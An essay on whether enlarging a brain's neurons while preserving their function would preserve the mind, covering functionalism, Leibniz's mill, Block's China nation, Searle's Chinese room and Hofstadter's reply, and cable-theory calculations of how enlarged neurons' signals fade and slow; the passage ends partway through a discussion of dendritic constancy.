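# Would a brain with larger neurons have the same mind? The argument from neuron size and substrate independence

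## The claim that a brain's size does not matter to its mind

The argument from neuron size, in the philosophy of mind, concerns what a mind depends on. It starts from a thought experiment in which every neuron (nerve cell) in a person's brain becomes twice as long and twice as wide but still sends the same signals to the same cells at the same times. The nerves still run to the same eyes, ears and muscles, so the person walks, talks and answers questions exactly as before. Many people judge that the person's thoughts and feelings would also stay the same. Some go further and suggest that if size makes no difference so long as the neurons keep doing their jobs, perhaps the material makes no difference either, and a mind could exist by virtue of processes running on a digital computer (a "digital mind").

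An essay on the website Reducing Suffering, mostly written in 2013, contains a version of this reasoning. The essay says it is plausible, at least "naively", that the size of a brain's parts shouldn't matter if the brain runs the same algorithm (the same step-by-step procedure), because nobody can tell from the inside how big the parts are. It gives the example of an electronic brain whose wires become twice as thick. From this and similar cases, the essay concludes that we care about the algorithm and mostly not about the hardware.

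The essay's question is moral, though. Its guiding rule is that two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you can't subjectively tell which one you are. This differs slightly from saying that the two minds are the same. By 2016 the author thought the rule slightly inadequate, partly because it is hard to say what counts as "telling". For example, requiring a correct spoken statement would exclude people who can't speak.

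### What a neuron does

Kelly explains in *Neurons and Glia* that nearly all neurons share a basic plan. The cell body contains the nucleus, branching arms called dendrites collect incoming signals, and a single long cable called the axon carries outgoing ones. Some axons are a fraction of a centimetre long and others extend more than a metre, so neurons in one human body already differ greatly in size.

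A membrane about five nanometres (five millionths of a millimetre) thick encloses the whole cell. It is an excellent electrical insulator, and ions (electrically charged atoms) can hardly cross it unaided. They cross mainly through ion channels, which are proteins in the membrane that open and close. Because the membrane keeps charges apart, there is a voltage between the inside and outside of the cell.

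Signals arriving at the dendrites open channels that let ions flow, which shifts the voltage. These shifts add up in the cell body. According to the website Neuroscientifically Challenged, a signal travels down the axon if the total reaches a critical threshold where the axon begins. This signal, called a spike or action potential, is a rapid rise and fall in voltage. At its far end, the axon meets other cells at junctions called synapses. The spike typically causes the release of chemicals there, called neurotransmitters, which act on the next cell.

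Robinson writes in *Neurons* that a typical brain neuron receives about 10,000 synaptic connections and sends its output to a similar number of cells. Robinson defines a neuron's information-processing function as the mapping from its pattern of inputs (which synapses are active and when) to the timing of its output spikes. By this definition, two neurons do the same thing if the same inputs at the same times always make them fire at the same times, whatever their size. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, so an enlarged neuron would have to change in the same way as the original, or the two would soon stop matching.

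A neuron "twice as large" would contain more molecules of the same kinds, since molecules have fixed sizes, and its membrane would still be about five nanometres thick. If the cell's length, width and height all double, its membrane area increases fourfold and its volume eightfold. Whether a living cell could tolerate these changes and keep its timing is a question for physics.

### Three ways for a brain to be bigger

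People who ask whether brain size matters are often asking about mental complexity rather than this operation. A second essay, Reducing Suffering's *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?*, acknowledges at the start that it mixes up "brain size" with "mental complexity". The two are easy to confuse because they tend to go together among animals.

A brain can be bigger because each of its neurons is larger, while the number of neurons and the wiring diagram stay the same.

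A brain can also be bigger because it has more neurons. Humans have roughly a thousand times as many as rodents, and the two brains also differ in what they can do. The essay reports a thought experiment from Robert Wiblin, who imagines a mouse, then a "Mouse+" with the same brain plus a lot of extra machinery. Mouse+ can do everything the mouse can and more. Its functional organisation is therefore different, so the example can't show what happens when a brain's size changes but its function stays the same.

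A brain can also be bigger because several parts, or one thick part, do a job that a single thin part could do. A large brain might use many neurons to carry a signal that a small brain carries with one. The doubled wire is a borderline case because it is one part made larger, but one can also view it as two thin wires side by side, carrying the same current. According to the essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the thickness of the wires as irrelevant, while a writer named Almond argues that a mind running on more redundant hardware deserves more value. They disagree about how much experience exists, which is a separate question from what the experience is like.

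The argument from neuron size is about larger neurons in unchanged number. Extra neurons and duplicated parts bear on it only indirectly.

### The views that the argument connects

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a simplified theory of pain. In this theory, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to stop, anxiety, and, if no stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. In humans, some kind of neural activity may play this role. If a silicon-based state in a Martian plays the same role, the Martian is also in pain. Functionalists say that pain is multiply realisable,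 meaning that physically different states can all be pain.

Computationalism is the form of functionalism on which the organisation that matters is computational. An early version modelled the mind on a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a table of rules. Under each rule, if the machine is in state S and receives input I, it goes into state S′ and produces output O. The rules don't specify what the machine is made of. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Computational Theory of Mind*, lists silicon chips, neurons, and pulleys and levers as things that could carry out the same computation. Some philosophers use "computationalism" more loosely, for the claim that mental processes are computations. One can accept that claim without accepting that causal roles fix every mental state. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, describes a version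 based on neural spikes. If the brain computes by manipulating the rate or timing of its spikes, then other mechanisms with the right organisation can carry out the same kind of computation, since rates and timings can exist in silicon as well as in cells.

Substrate independence is the claim that a mind can exist in any material that supports the right organisation, which a bucket of sand does not do as it stands. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta traces a closely related idea, medium independence, to the philosopher John Haugeland's work on computers. Haugeland also required that the material support the necessary structure. Chirimuuta distinguishes what a different material could do in principle from what it could feasibly do, given limits on energy, time and space. Substrate independence is usually a claim about what is possible in principle. Paul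 Thagard, a critic, notes in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* that if the claim were true, it would be more plausible that people could survive death by uploading their minds to computers, and cognitive scientists could study thought without the details of neurons and hormones.

Size independence is the claim that changing the physical size of a brain's parts, while keeping their function and material the same, does not change the mind. It is a much more modest claim than substrate independence.

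Functionalism implies size independence, because if causal roles fix the mind, a change in size that preserves those roles also preserves the mind. The argument from neuron size goes in the opposite direction, from size independence to the more ambitious claim of functionalism, and that inference needs extra support.

### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Neurons can be enlarged with their function preserved.
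2. If they were, the mind would be unchanged.
3. The best explanation of this is that function alone fixes the mind.
4. So another material with the same function would support the same mind.

Step 1 is a claim about cells, so scientific evidence bears on it. Physicists and physiologists can calculate how a signal's speed and strength change when a dendrite or an axon grows. Biologists can compare neurons of the same type in large and small animals, and experimenters can enlarge neurons and record what changes. Step 1 could also be read as a claim about what is conceivable, in which case its failure in real cells would count less against it. The thought experiment would then concern a cell that nobody could build, and readers would have to judge it without evidence from real cases.

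No instrument can measure whether a mind is unchanged, so step 2 depends on other kinds of evidence. One is people's judgements about the case, alongside older stories in which brains or machines grow, such as the mill that Leibniz imagined walking into. Another is the predictions of theories of consciousness. A theory that ties experience to the pattern of signals may give a different answer for the enlarged brain than one that ties it to electric fields or some other physical quantity.

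Step 3 is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how its explanation compares with rivals. One well-known rival is biological naturalism, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* defines as the view that consciousness requires an organic, living substrate. A biological naturalist can accept steps 1 and 2 and say that the mind is unchanged because the enlarged brain is still alive and organic. The relevant evidence is whatever would favour one explanation over the other.

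Step 4 follows from step 3 only if some other material can have the same function. The usual evidence for this is a family of arguments in which a surgeon replaces neurons with silicon chips one at a time, and the question is when, if ever, the mind would change. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen regards an argument of this kind as the strongest one for substrate independence, but raises doubts about it. To conclude that a digital mind is possible, we must also assume that a digital computer can have the relevant function by running a program.

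### The same function, at which level of detail?

All four steps depend on the idea of "the same function", which has no fixed meaning until we choose a level of detail. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives the standard definition of a functional organisation. You specify one by listing its components, the possible states of each component, and the rules for how each component's next state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on outside inputs, along with the rules for outputs. The definition leaves open what the components are made of. But you can divide the same brain into components in many ways. A very coarse division has two components, the left and right hemispheres, while a finer one has billions of neurons, and you could divide the brain more finely still.

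Suppose a neuron receives a burst of inputs and fires two spikes, say after 12 and 19 milliseconds. Suppose its double-sized counterpart then receives the same burst.

Suppose the large neuron also fires at 12 and 19 milliseconds. If we describe only the spikes, the two cells have done the same thing. A finer description gives the voltage at every point along the dendrites at every moment. The two cells may well differ in these voltages, because signals could fade more along one branch and less along another and still bring the cell body to its threshold on time. An even finer description includes individual molecular events, such as each ion passing through each channel, and at this level the two cells cannot match. Robinson describes the voltage across a membrane as a difference in the "concentration" of unbalanced charge between its two sides. The large neuron has four times as much membrane,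 so the same change in voltage takes about four times as many ions.

Whether step 1 is true depends on the level of description. It is false for molecular events by simple arithmetic and an open question for voltages, while for spikes it requires only that the timing be right. Step 2 becomes harder to defend as the description includes less, because more can change while the "function" stays the same, and it is more likely that one of those changes matters to the mind. Someone who defends step 1 for spikes therefore has to defend step 2 for spikes as well, and can't rely on the confidence people feel about a brain matched down to its voltages.

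Chalmers chooses a level of detail fine enough to determine how a system is disposed to behave, and he thinks the level of neurons probably suffices for a brain. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, doubts that a perfect functional duplicate is possible. If a process takes a millisecond longer in the copy, or a few more ions cross a membrane, the copy does something slightly different, so he concludes that functional similarity comes in degrees. Chalmers's reply is that brains are noisy. A neuron's response to a given input varies within a range, so a copy that responds within that range matches the neuron as well as the neuron can reliably match itself. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons' own activity also changes them, so small differences build up over time, and comparing single responses misses this. A match between the enlarged brain and the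 original over one second is therefore weaker evidence of functional similarity than a match over a year.

Spikes alone may not make a complete level of description. *Is the mind a program?* calls the idea that patterns of spiking entirely govern the mind the *neuron doctrine*, and proposes causal closure as the test of it. A description is causally closed if the things it includes are enough to determine what happens next. Chirimuuta's work gives a reason to doubt that a description of spikes alone meets this test, since a spike typically ends in the release of neurotransmitters at a chemical synapse, and chemical signalling depends on the shapes of particular proteins and on how tightly particular molecules bind. An enlarged neuron still has those proteins and molecules, only more of them, while a silicon chip has neither. A description detailed enough to mention them can therefore fit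 the enlarged brain, apart from their numbers, but cannot fit the chip.

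## Thought experiments that enlarge or rebuild the brain

In *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz imagines a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged in proportion until a person could walk into it as into a mill. Inside, the visitor would find parts pushing on one another, but nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception belongs to a simple substance (one without parts) and not to a machine.

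Leibniz's argument against materialism, the view that matter by itself can think, assumes that enlarging a machine doesn't change whether it thinks. If growth could destroy whatever made the machine think, finding no thought in the enlarged mill would not show that the original machine lacked it. Leibniz states this assumption elsewhere. Lodge (2014), in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, collects the passages, including a 1702 letter in which Leibniz writes that a mill and a more refined machine differ only as "greater and less". Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, connects this to a common view of the period, that small bodies push each other by the same rules as large ones.

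The premise that size makes no difference can therefore support opposite conclusions. A functionalist starts from the claim that the small machine thinks and concludes that the giant one does too. Leibniz argues that nothing in the giant machine perceives, so nothing in the small one does either. The premise can't settle who is right, because it implies only that the two machines are alike. Whether either has a mind has to be decided on other grounds. In the neuron case, those grounds are our confidence that people with ordinary brains have minds. Leibniz shared that confidence, but he didn't think it was the brain that perceived.

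### Why Leibniz thought the mill was empty

Section 17 of *Monadology* is only a few sentences long and gives no reason why the visitor will never find an explanation. Scholars have proposed different reasons.

Duncan reads the passage as an argument from inexplicability. Leibniz argues in his *New Essays*, a reply to John Locke from the same period, that God would not create a world with unexplainable connections, so if nobody could ever explain thought by the shapes and motions of matter, then thought does not arise naturally from matter. On this reading, the mill is meant to persuade readers by having them picture the wheels and notice that nothing they see is the right sort of thing to explain a perception.

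The weakness of this argument is that people are bad at judging what nobody could ever explain. Duncan points out that a few lines earlier in the *New Essays*, Leibniz used the same reasoning against Newton's theory of gravity. He could not conceive of a mechanical explanation for how matter attracts other matter at a distance, so he concluded that matter has no such power. Newton was closer to the truth. This mistake is a reason to doubt the method, though Duncan cautions that thought might remain inexplicable even if we allow non-mechanical physical forces.

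Lodge prefers a reading based on unity. Three sections before the mill, Leibniz describes perception as a state that represents a multitude in a unity. When you look at a street, you take in many things in one state. On this reading, no machine perceives, because matter is always divisible and so a machine is never a unity in the sense Leibniz requires. The philosopher Margaret Wilson had earlier suggested that Leibniz meant the unity of *conscious* experience. Lodge rejects this because Leibniz thought many perceptions are not conscious.

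Duncan objects to Lodge's reading too. He thinks section 17 is part of Leibniz's case *for* that description of perception, so Leibniz can't also be assuming it there. And a materialist would refuse to accept the description. Lodge replies that Leibniz had already established by section 14 that simple substances have states of this kind, and was only giving them a name. He admits that Leibniz never mentions unity in section 17.

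Lodge also finds a reading based on activity in a draft letter to Queen Sophie Charlotte and in an essay on the souls of humans and animals. Leibniz took matter to be passive, able to receive and pass on motion but not to start it. On this reading, perceiving is an activity, so a system of passive parts can't perceive, however complicated it is.

If Leibniz was relying on unity or activity, his argument doesn't depend on the enlargement, since a machine has parts and is passive at every size. Lodge likewise says that the mill adds no premise and only helps us picture what is available to a mechanical explanation.

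Materialists usually reply that seeing the parts of a thing isn't the same as seeing what they do together. If you walked around inside an enlarged mechanical calculator, you would see teeth pushing teeth, but you wouldn't see a sum. You could still work out that the machine is adding by learning which wheel positions stand for which digits and following the carries from wheel to wheel. Leibniz could fairly answer that we know how wheels add, whereas nobody can say how wheels would perceive. The materialist reply doesn't show that perceiving is like adding, but it does show that failing to notice something while standing among the parts is weak evidence that it isn't there.

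### A nation that runs a mind

Most modern versions rebuild the brain as well as enlarge it. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block begins with a body that looks like yours but has a group of little men in its head. A card on a bulletin board shows the system's current state. Each man has one job. For example, if the card reads G and the light for input 17 comes on, one man presses output button 191 and changes the card to M. Together, the men carry out a complete table of rules that describes you.

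Block then scales this up by imagining that the government of China gives each of a billion citizens a two-way radio and one of these jobs, while satellites display the current state in the sky. For an hour, the nation controls an artificial body by radio, and the whole system reacts to every input as you would. According to the simplest form of functionalism, the system has your mental states. Block doubts this, especially for qualia, the felt qualities of experiences such as pain. He accuses functionalism of "liberalism", which means attributing minds to things that lack them.

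People often retell the story with each citizen playing the part of a neuron. The essay on brain size from Reducing Suffering does this, while noting that a human brain has about 85 billion neurons, far too many for a billion people to stand in for. In Block's own version, each citizen carries out one rule from the table, and nothing in the nation corresponds to a neuron. The nation is therefore a much looser match to a brain than an enlarged brain would be, because it copies how the whole system moves from state to state but leaves out the signals between cells.

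Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that a billion people wouldn't be nearly enough. Sayan (1987) reports in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* that they put the minimum at 10<sup>30,000,000</sup>. Numbers this large arise because a table of rules needs entries for every overall state the system can be in, and even a hundred million on-off switches have about that many combined settings. Nobody can picture a crowd of this size, so a reaction to a billion people with radios may be a poor guide to the system that functionalism describes. The reply makes Block's intuition less trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the system would have experiences.

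Another objection is that the nation would be too slow to hold a conversation or play cards. Block doesn't think this matters. He imagines meeting intelligent beings who look almost inanimate until we speed up film of them and see them talking to each other. They can make sense of us only in slow motion. It would be odd to deny that they have minds because they operate at a different speed from us. The same reasoning would apply to an enlarged brain whose signals all took proportionally longer, though it would fall out of step with its eyes and muscles unless they slowed down too.

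### A body rebuilt from tiny spaceships

A natural explanation for doubting that the nation has a mind is that its parts already have minds. Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, had ruled out such cases by stipulating that nothing that feels pain can divide into parts that each have the kind of organisation required for feeling pain. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single sufferer.

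Block's second case is a counterexample to rules of this sort. In a distant region of the universe, matter is infinitely divisible, and there are intelligent people smaller than our elementary particles. They build spaceships the size of electrons and protons and fly them to imitate those particles, so that masses of ships behave just like oxygen and carbon. You move there without knowing this. You eat the local food and breathe the local air, and after a few years the ships have replaced most of the matter in your body. Block thinks you would be no less able to think or feel pain, because the electrochemical processes at your synapses would be working as they always had.

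In both cases beings with minds do the work of a person's parts, but Block judges the cases differently. He explains the difference by what each case preserves. The spaceships change your microphysics in a way that no psychological or neurophysiological test would detect. The nation has nothing like your neurophysiology, and perhaps not your psychology either. Block suggests that our intuitions follow a "not unreasonable" view that our mental states depend on having the psychology or neurophysiology we have.

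Block also separates feeling from believing. Suppose little men carried out each of a person's basic psychological operations, such as storing a sentence or comparing two items. Every true psychological theory about people might then be true of that system, and Block thinks this would be a good reason to say it remembers and believes things. He sees no comparable reason to say it feels pain. So the claim that an altered brain has "the same mind" may be better supported for its beliefs than for its pains.

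### Water pipes and an Earth-sized brain

Searle's *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980) is about understanding rather than pain. His main example is a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a program's rules for manipulating symbols. Searle says the man doesn't understand Chinese, and neither would anything else that merely ran the program, such as a system of water pipes. He calls stones, wind and water pipes "the wrong kind of stuff".

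Searle's argument doesn't depend on the size of the pipes. He holds that a material can think only if it has the same causal powers as a brain. It doesn't have to be carbon or have any particular chemistry, and he allows that Martians might think with brains made from something else. He compares thinking to lactation and photosynthesis, because nobody expects a computer simulation of either to produce milk or sugar.

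Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett reprinted Searle's paper in their collection *The Mind's I* (1981), followed by a critical "reflection" by Hofstadter. Hofstadter gives a version of the obvious functionalist reply, that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. He thinks readers miss this because they picture a man with some bits of paper, when a program that could hold a conversation would fill millions or billions of pages. Searle complained in a 1982 review that the reflection contained an invented quotation from him. Dennett admitted in a letter to The New York Review of Books that he and Hofstadter had misquoted Searle as writing of "a few slips of paper", but denied that they had done so deliberately.

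Hofstadter's more useful contribution is a set of five knobs that, he suggests, generate thought experiments of this kind. They control:

- the material of the simulation
- how finely it copies the brain (particles, cells or ideas)
- its physical size
- the size and nature of the "demon" who carries out the steps
- the demon's speed

In the Chinese room, Hofstadter's five knobs are set to paper, ideas, the size of a room, a human demon and a slow pace. He compares this with a case from John Haugeland, in which a woman's neurons can no longer send neurotransmitters to each other, and a tiny, very fast demon compensates by tickling each synapse at exactly the right moment. This case changes all five settings, to neurons, cell firing, the size of a brain, a tiny demon and a very fast pace. Searle's verdict also changes. He accepts that the woman still understands, because her neurons have the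 right causal powers and only need some help.

Hofstadter then enlarges the woman's brain until it is as big as the Earth and the demon is as big as a person, and he slows the demon to a human pace. He argues that nothing relevant has changed, so if we listened to the woman and ignored the demon before, we should still do so now. This appeal to consistency is probably the closest any of these authors comes to the argument from neuron size. Hofstadter doesn't claim that an Earth-sized brain seems conscious when you picture it.

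But the knobs for size and material don't turn independently. A brain about 15 centimetres long has to become roughly 85 million times longer to match the Earth's diameter. Hofstadter assumes that one can enlarge any chemical process to a visible scale, but molecules have a fixed size. If the giant brain keeps real molecules, its cell bodies are around a kilometre across but their membranes are still five nanometres thick. A membrane in proportion would be about 40 centimetres thick, and the builders would have to make it from a different material that only imitates the original chemistry.

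Speed is a similar problem. Light takes about 43 milliseconds to cross the Earth's diameter, so no signal could keep the original brain's timing across such distances. A demon working at human speed, visiting one synapse per second, would take about 27 million years to visit every synapse once in a brain with 85 billion neurons and about 10,000 synapses on each. Hofstadter remarks that it is hard to identify with a woman whose answers arrive once a century.

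### A Lego computer and a microscopic one

One thought experiment in Reducing Suffering's essay on brain size uses machines instead of brains. It compares a Turing machine built out of Lego with an atomic-scale machine that performs the same operations. The author's intuition is that the two deserve roughly equal moral weight, because they run the same algorithm and would produce the same behaviour if each were connected to a robot.

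The essay considers an objection. You could rearrange the atoms of the Lego machine into millions of microscopic computers, so perhaps the larger machine should count for more. The author replies that what matter *could* become is different from what it is. One could rearrange a universe containing one tiny creature with a stubbed toe into a vast number of such creatures, but that doesn't make the single stubbed toe a catastrophe. (Bostrom's divided wires raise a related question about how much experience a large machine contains.)

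The Lego case relies on the conclusion of the argument from neuron size, since the machines count as equal only because they run the same algorithm. Someone who thinks experience requires living tissue would also treat the machines as equal, by giving neither any weight. Agreeing that they are equal therefore tells us little about whether an algorithm is enough for a mind.

### What changes besides size

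| Case | Size | Material | Speed | Do parts have minds? | Author's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled neurons | Twice as long and wide | Same | Same, by stipulation | No | Same mind |
| Leibniz's mill | Large enough to enter | Same | Not stated | No | No machine perceives, at any size |
| Block's nation | A country | People and radios | Slower | Yes | Doubtful that it feels anything |
| Block's spaceship body | Same as before | Ships in place of particles | Same | Yes | Same mind |
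| Searle's water pipes | Not stated | Pipes and water | Not stated | No | No understanding |
| Hofstadter's giant brain | The Earth | Supposedly the same | Far slower | Only the demon | She still understands |
| Lego machine in Reducing Suffering | Far larger than its twin | Plastic bricks | Slower in practice | No | Roughly equal moral weight |

Most people find doubled neurons harmless and a thinking nation absurd, but the table gives little support for attributing this difference to scale. The nation differs from a brain in every column, so scale is only one possible explanation. The spaceship body also has parts with minds and strange materials, but Block finds it harmless, so neither feature is enough to make a case seem absurd. His slow-moving aliens suggest that slowness isn't enough either.

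Enlarging a normal brain to the size of the Earth takes about 26 doublings. If one doubling makes no difference to the mind, it can seem arbitrary to object to the next, but this argument only covers brains whose function stays the same. At some point before the brain is as large as the Earth, keeping its function the same becomes physically impossible, and each further doubling changes the timing or the chemistry as well. You can therefore accept the first doubling and reject the twenty-sixth without claiming that size matters in itself.

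The observer's position also changes, and I suspect this explains a good deal.

We picture a person with doubled neurons as someone talking to us, but we picture Leibniz's mill from the inside, among the wheels, with no person in view. Apparent size can sway us even when nothing about the mind has changed. Reducing Suffering mentions that some drone operators call the people they kill "bug splats" because the victims look so small on the screen, and that insects attract more sympathy when seen from close up. In these examples, looking bigger makes a creature seem more like someone. Enlarging the mill instead makes the mind seem to vanish, because a walk through it shows only parts, while a close-up of an insect still shows a whole animal.

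### How far to trust the verdicts

The verdicts in the table are mostly the reactions of individual authors. Block writes "I think not" about the spaceships, and the Lego comparison rests on what one essayist's "intuition says". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls functionalism the "received" view among philosophers of mind and cognitive science. Its popularity isn't separate evidence about enlarged brains, because functionalists are already committed to size independence. Block thought functionalism had begun as a useful hypothesis that people came to treat as established without good arguments.

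Intuitions about which things have minds are especially shaky. Block concedes that a lump of grey tissue seems no more likely to have experiences than a group of little men. We accept that brains can have experiences because we have both brains and experiences, but we have no such knowledge about nations. He also considers the objection that you might turn out to be one of these systems, for example if X-rays showed thousands of trained fleas running your head. Block replies that supposing this of someone who has experiences assumes the point in dispute, that a flea-run head can have them.

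The matching question about neuron size is much less far-fetched. If a scan showed that your neurons were somewhat wider than average, you would have no reason to doubt that you feel pain. We have better grounds for this than imagination, because neurons of many sizes already work together in ordinary conscious people. This evidence covers only modest differences, though, and neurons of different sizes often do different jobs.

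Asking the person with the enlarged brain wouldn't reveal whether her experience had changed. The thought experiment guarantees that she would say she felt exactly as before, whether or not she did. Block makes a similar point about his artificial systems, arguing that the best explanation of their screams is that someone designed them to scream as we do.

The more serious difficulty is that functionalists and their critics can both accept that larger neurons would leave the mind unchanged, so this judgement does not favour either side. Block's explanation of his own intuitions predicts it. Larger neurons leave a person's psychology alone and keep most of their neurophysiology, so they should seem as harmless as the spaceships. Searle, as a biological naturalist, can accept it too. The two sides disagree about cases that keep the brain's organisation but replace its biology, such as the nation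 and the water pipes, and those cases offer no shared judgement to build on.

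## What physics says happens to an enlarged neuron

Step 1 of the argument is that enlarged neurons could go on working as before. Whether they could depends largely on how electricity moves along a thin, leaky tube. William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) developed the theory of this in 1855 to work out how signals would fade along the planned transatlantic telegraph cable. Physiologists later applied his "cable theory" to nerves. Rall (1977), in *Core conductor theory and cable properties of neurons*, sets out the version neuroscientists use.

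The simplest enlargement, called isometric scaling, multiplies every length and width in the neuron by the same factor, k, without changing the materials. The membrane keeps its thickness and density of ion channels, and the cell contains the same salty fluid. Membrane area grows as k² and volume as k³.

Even this "unchanged" membrane requires the cell to make k² times as many channels. Gorur-Shandilya, Marder and O'Leary (2020), in *Activity-dependent compensation of cell size is vulnerable to targeted deletion*, simulated a regularly firing neuron and found that increasing its surface area without adding channels could silence it. Adding channels of every type in proportion to the area restored the original firing.

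### How a voltage fades along a fibre

A dendrite works a bit like a leaky garden hose. Current that enters at one end can flow along the core or escape through the wall, and the voltage fades as current escapes. Four quantities determine how this goes:

- d, the fibre's diameter
- R<sub>i</sub>, the resistivity of the fluid inside (in Ω·cm), which measures how strongly the fluid resists current
- R<sub>m</sub>, the resistance of one square centimetre of membrane (in Ω·cm²)
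- C<sub>m</sub>, the capacitance of one square centimetre of membrane, meaning how much charge it stores per volt

The first three give the length constant, λ:

λ = √((d/4) × (R<sub>m</sub>/R<sub>i</sub>))

Rall explains the length constant, λ, as the length of fibre for which the resistance along the core equals the resistance out through the membrane. In a very long fibre, a steady voltage falls to about 37% of its starting value over one length constant. Dividing a fibre's actual length by λ gives its electrotonic length, L, which is a better guide to how much the voltage fades than the length in micrometres. Rall gives electrotonic lengths from about 0.1 to 1 or 2 for single dendritic branches.

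The membrane also takes time to charge and discharge. Its time constant, τ = R<sub>m</sub>C<sub>m</sub>, is the time in which the voltage across an isolated patch decays to 37% of its initial value. The time constant doesn't depend on the size of the patch, because a larger patch stores more charge but leaks it proportionally faster.

The scaling rules here are an original derivation from these definitions. Under isometric scaling, the fibre's diameter d and length both grow by a factor of k, but λ grows only as √k. The fibre's electrotonic length therefore grows as k/√k = √k, making it electrically longer even though its proportions are unchanged. The time constant does not change.

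Olsen, Nadim and colleagues (1996), in *Uniform growth and neuronal integration*, reach the same conclusion by comparing currents. The current leaking through the membrane increases as k², faster than the current flowing along the core, which increases in proportion to k.

### The same fibre at five sizes

A dendrite 1 µm wide and 500 µm long, with R<sub>m</sub> = 20,000 Ω·cm² and R<sub>i</sub> = 50 Ω·cm, has a length constant of 1 mm and therefore an electrotonic length of 0.5. These values of R<sub>m</sub> and R<sub>i</sub> are both favourable to the signal. In *Neuronal morphologies built for reliable physiology in a rhythmic motor circuit*, Otopalik and colleagues (2019) used cable models with R<sub>m</sub> from 1,000 to 20,000 Ω·cm² and R<sub>i</sub> from 50 to 300 Ω·cm.

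If the far end is sealed, so that no current leaks out there, the fraction of a steady voltage that reaches it is 1/cosh L, where cosh L is the average of e<sup>L</sup> and e<sup>−L</sup>. For L = 0.5 this is 89%. A tenfold enlargement raises L to 0.5 × √10 = 1.58, and only 39% reaches the far end.

The table also gives the time a spike would take to travel the length of an unmyelinated axon (one without an insulating sheath) that is 1 µm wide and 1 mm long before enlargement.

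| Enlargement | Size of the dendrite | Electrotonic length | Steady voltage at far end | Spike's travel time in the axon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 µm × 0.5 mm | 0.50 | 89% | 2.1 ms |
| 2 times | 2 µm × 1 mm | 0.71 | 79% | 3.0 ms |
| 10 times | 10 µm × 5 mm | 1.58 | 39% | 6.7 ms |
| 100 times | 0.1 mm × 5 cm | 5.0 | 1.3% | 21 ms |
| 1,000 times | 1 mm × 50 cm | 15.8 | 0.00003% | 67 ms |

The loss is greater with less favourable constants. With R<sub>i</sub> at 100 Ω·cm, the dendrite passes 79% of the voltage at its original size and 21% when enlarged tenfold. These figures are for steady voltages, which dendrites transmit better than the brief signals that real synapses produce. Olsen and colleagues find that isometric growth weakens and delays synaptic signals and smooths out their fast changes.

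The doubled neuron loses much less, but the extra fading always weakens its signals, especially those from the most distant synapses. Noise would instead raise the neuron's response on some occasions and lower it on others. The drop from 89% to 79% therefore isn't the kind of noise that Chalmers allows for when he compares a copy with its original.

### Spikes that arrive late

Spikes don't fade in this way, because channels along the axon regenerate them as they travel. Rall compares a spike to the chain reaction that moves along a lighted fuse. But enlargement can change when a spike arrives.

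In an unmyelinated axon, conduction speed is roughly proportional to the square root of diameter. *Thermal block of action potentials is primarily due to voltage-dependent potassium currents* gives the mathematical reason. If you measure distance along the axon in units proportional to the square root of its diameter, the cable equation no longer contains the diameter. A spike then covers the same number of these units per millisecond in every axon with the same membrane. An axon enlarged k times is k times longer but conducts only √k times faster, so the delay grows as √k.

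The travel times in the table use a speed of 0.47 metres per second for a 1 µm fibre, which follows from the model fitted in *Simulation insights on the compound action potential in multifascicular nerves* (2025).

The square-root rule may not hold for every axon. *Neural bottlenecks* (2025) estimates an exponent of 0.64 instead of 0.5 for the larger axons in a hawkmoth's neck, which would cut the extra delay from doubling an axon's length and diameter from 41% to about 28%. But the estimate comes from comparing a distribution of speeds with a separately measured distribution of diameters, and the moth's axons may differ in their channels as well as their widths, so it doesn't show how one axon would behave if it grew and kept the same kind of membrane. *An Optimized Structure-Function Design Principle Underlies Efficient Signaling Dynamics in Neurons* (2018) cites evidence that speed rises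 in direct proportion to diameter in very fine unmyelinated axons of vertebrates. If speed stayed proportional to diameter as such an axon grew, enlarging it would add no delay.

Many longer axons are wrapped in myelin, an insulator interrupted by short gaps called nodes. The nodes regenerate the spike, and they are further apart in thicker fibres. Schmidt and Knösche (2019), in *Action potential propagation and synchronisation in myelinated axons*, attribute the nearly linear relation between speed and diameter mostly to this wider spacing and to the longer length constant. A spike takes the same time to travel along a myelinated axon that is k times longer and k times faster. But the myelin has to thicken along with the axon. The speed estimates in *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* (2025) assume an optimised ratio between the width of the axon and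 the width of the whole fibre. An enlarged fibre could keep that ratio by adding layers of ordinary membrane.

The brain contains both myelinated and unmyelinated axons, so isometric scaling doesn't slow it evenly. Suppose two spikes, one along each kind of axon, both take 5 ms to reach a neuron and arrive together. In the doubled brain, the spike on the myelinated axon still takes 5 ms, but the other takes 7.1 ms, and in the tenfold brain it takes 15.8 ms. A neuron that used to fire because the two spikes coincided might no longer fire. The sequence of events can therefore change, unlike in a case such as Block's slow-motion aliens, where every process slows by the same factor.

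### The same firing rate with a different pattern

A working neuron receives thousands of signals, and the effects of enlargement on them can partly cancel out. Cuntz, Bird and colleagues used cable theory in *A general principle of dendritic constancy* (2019) to calculate how a cell responds when active synapses are scattered across its dendrites. For a given density of synapses, the response didn't depend on the dendrites' length.

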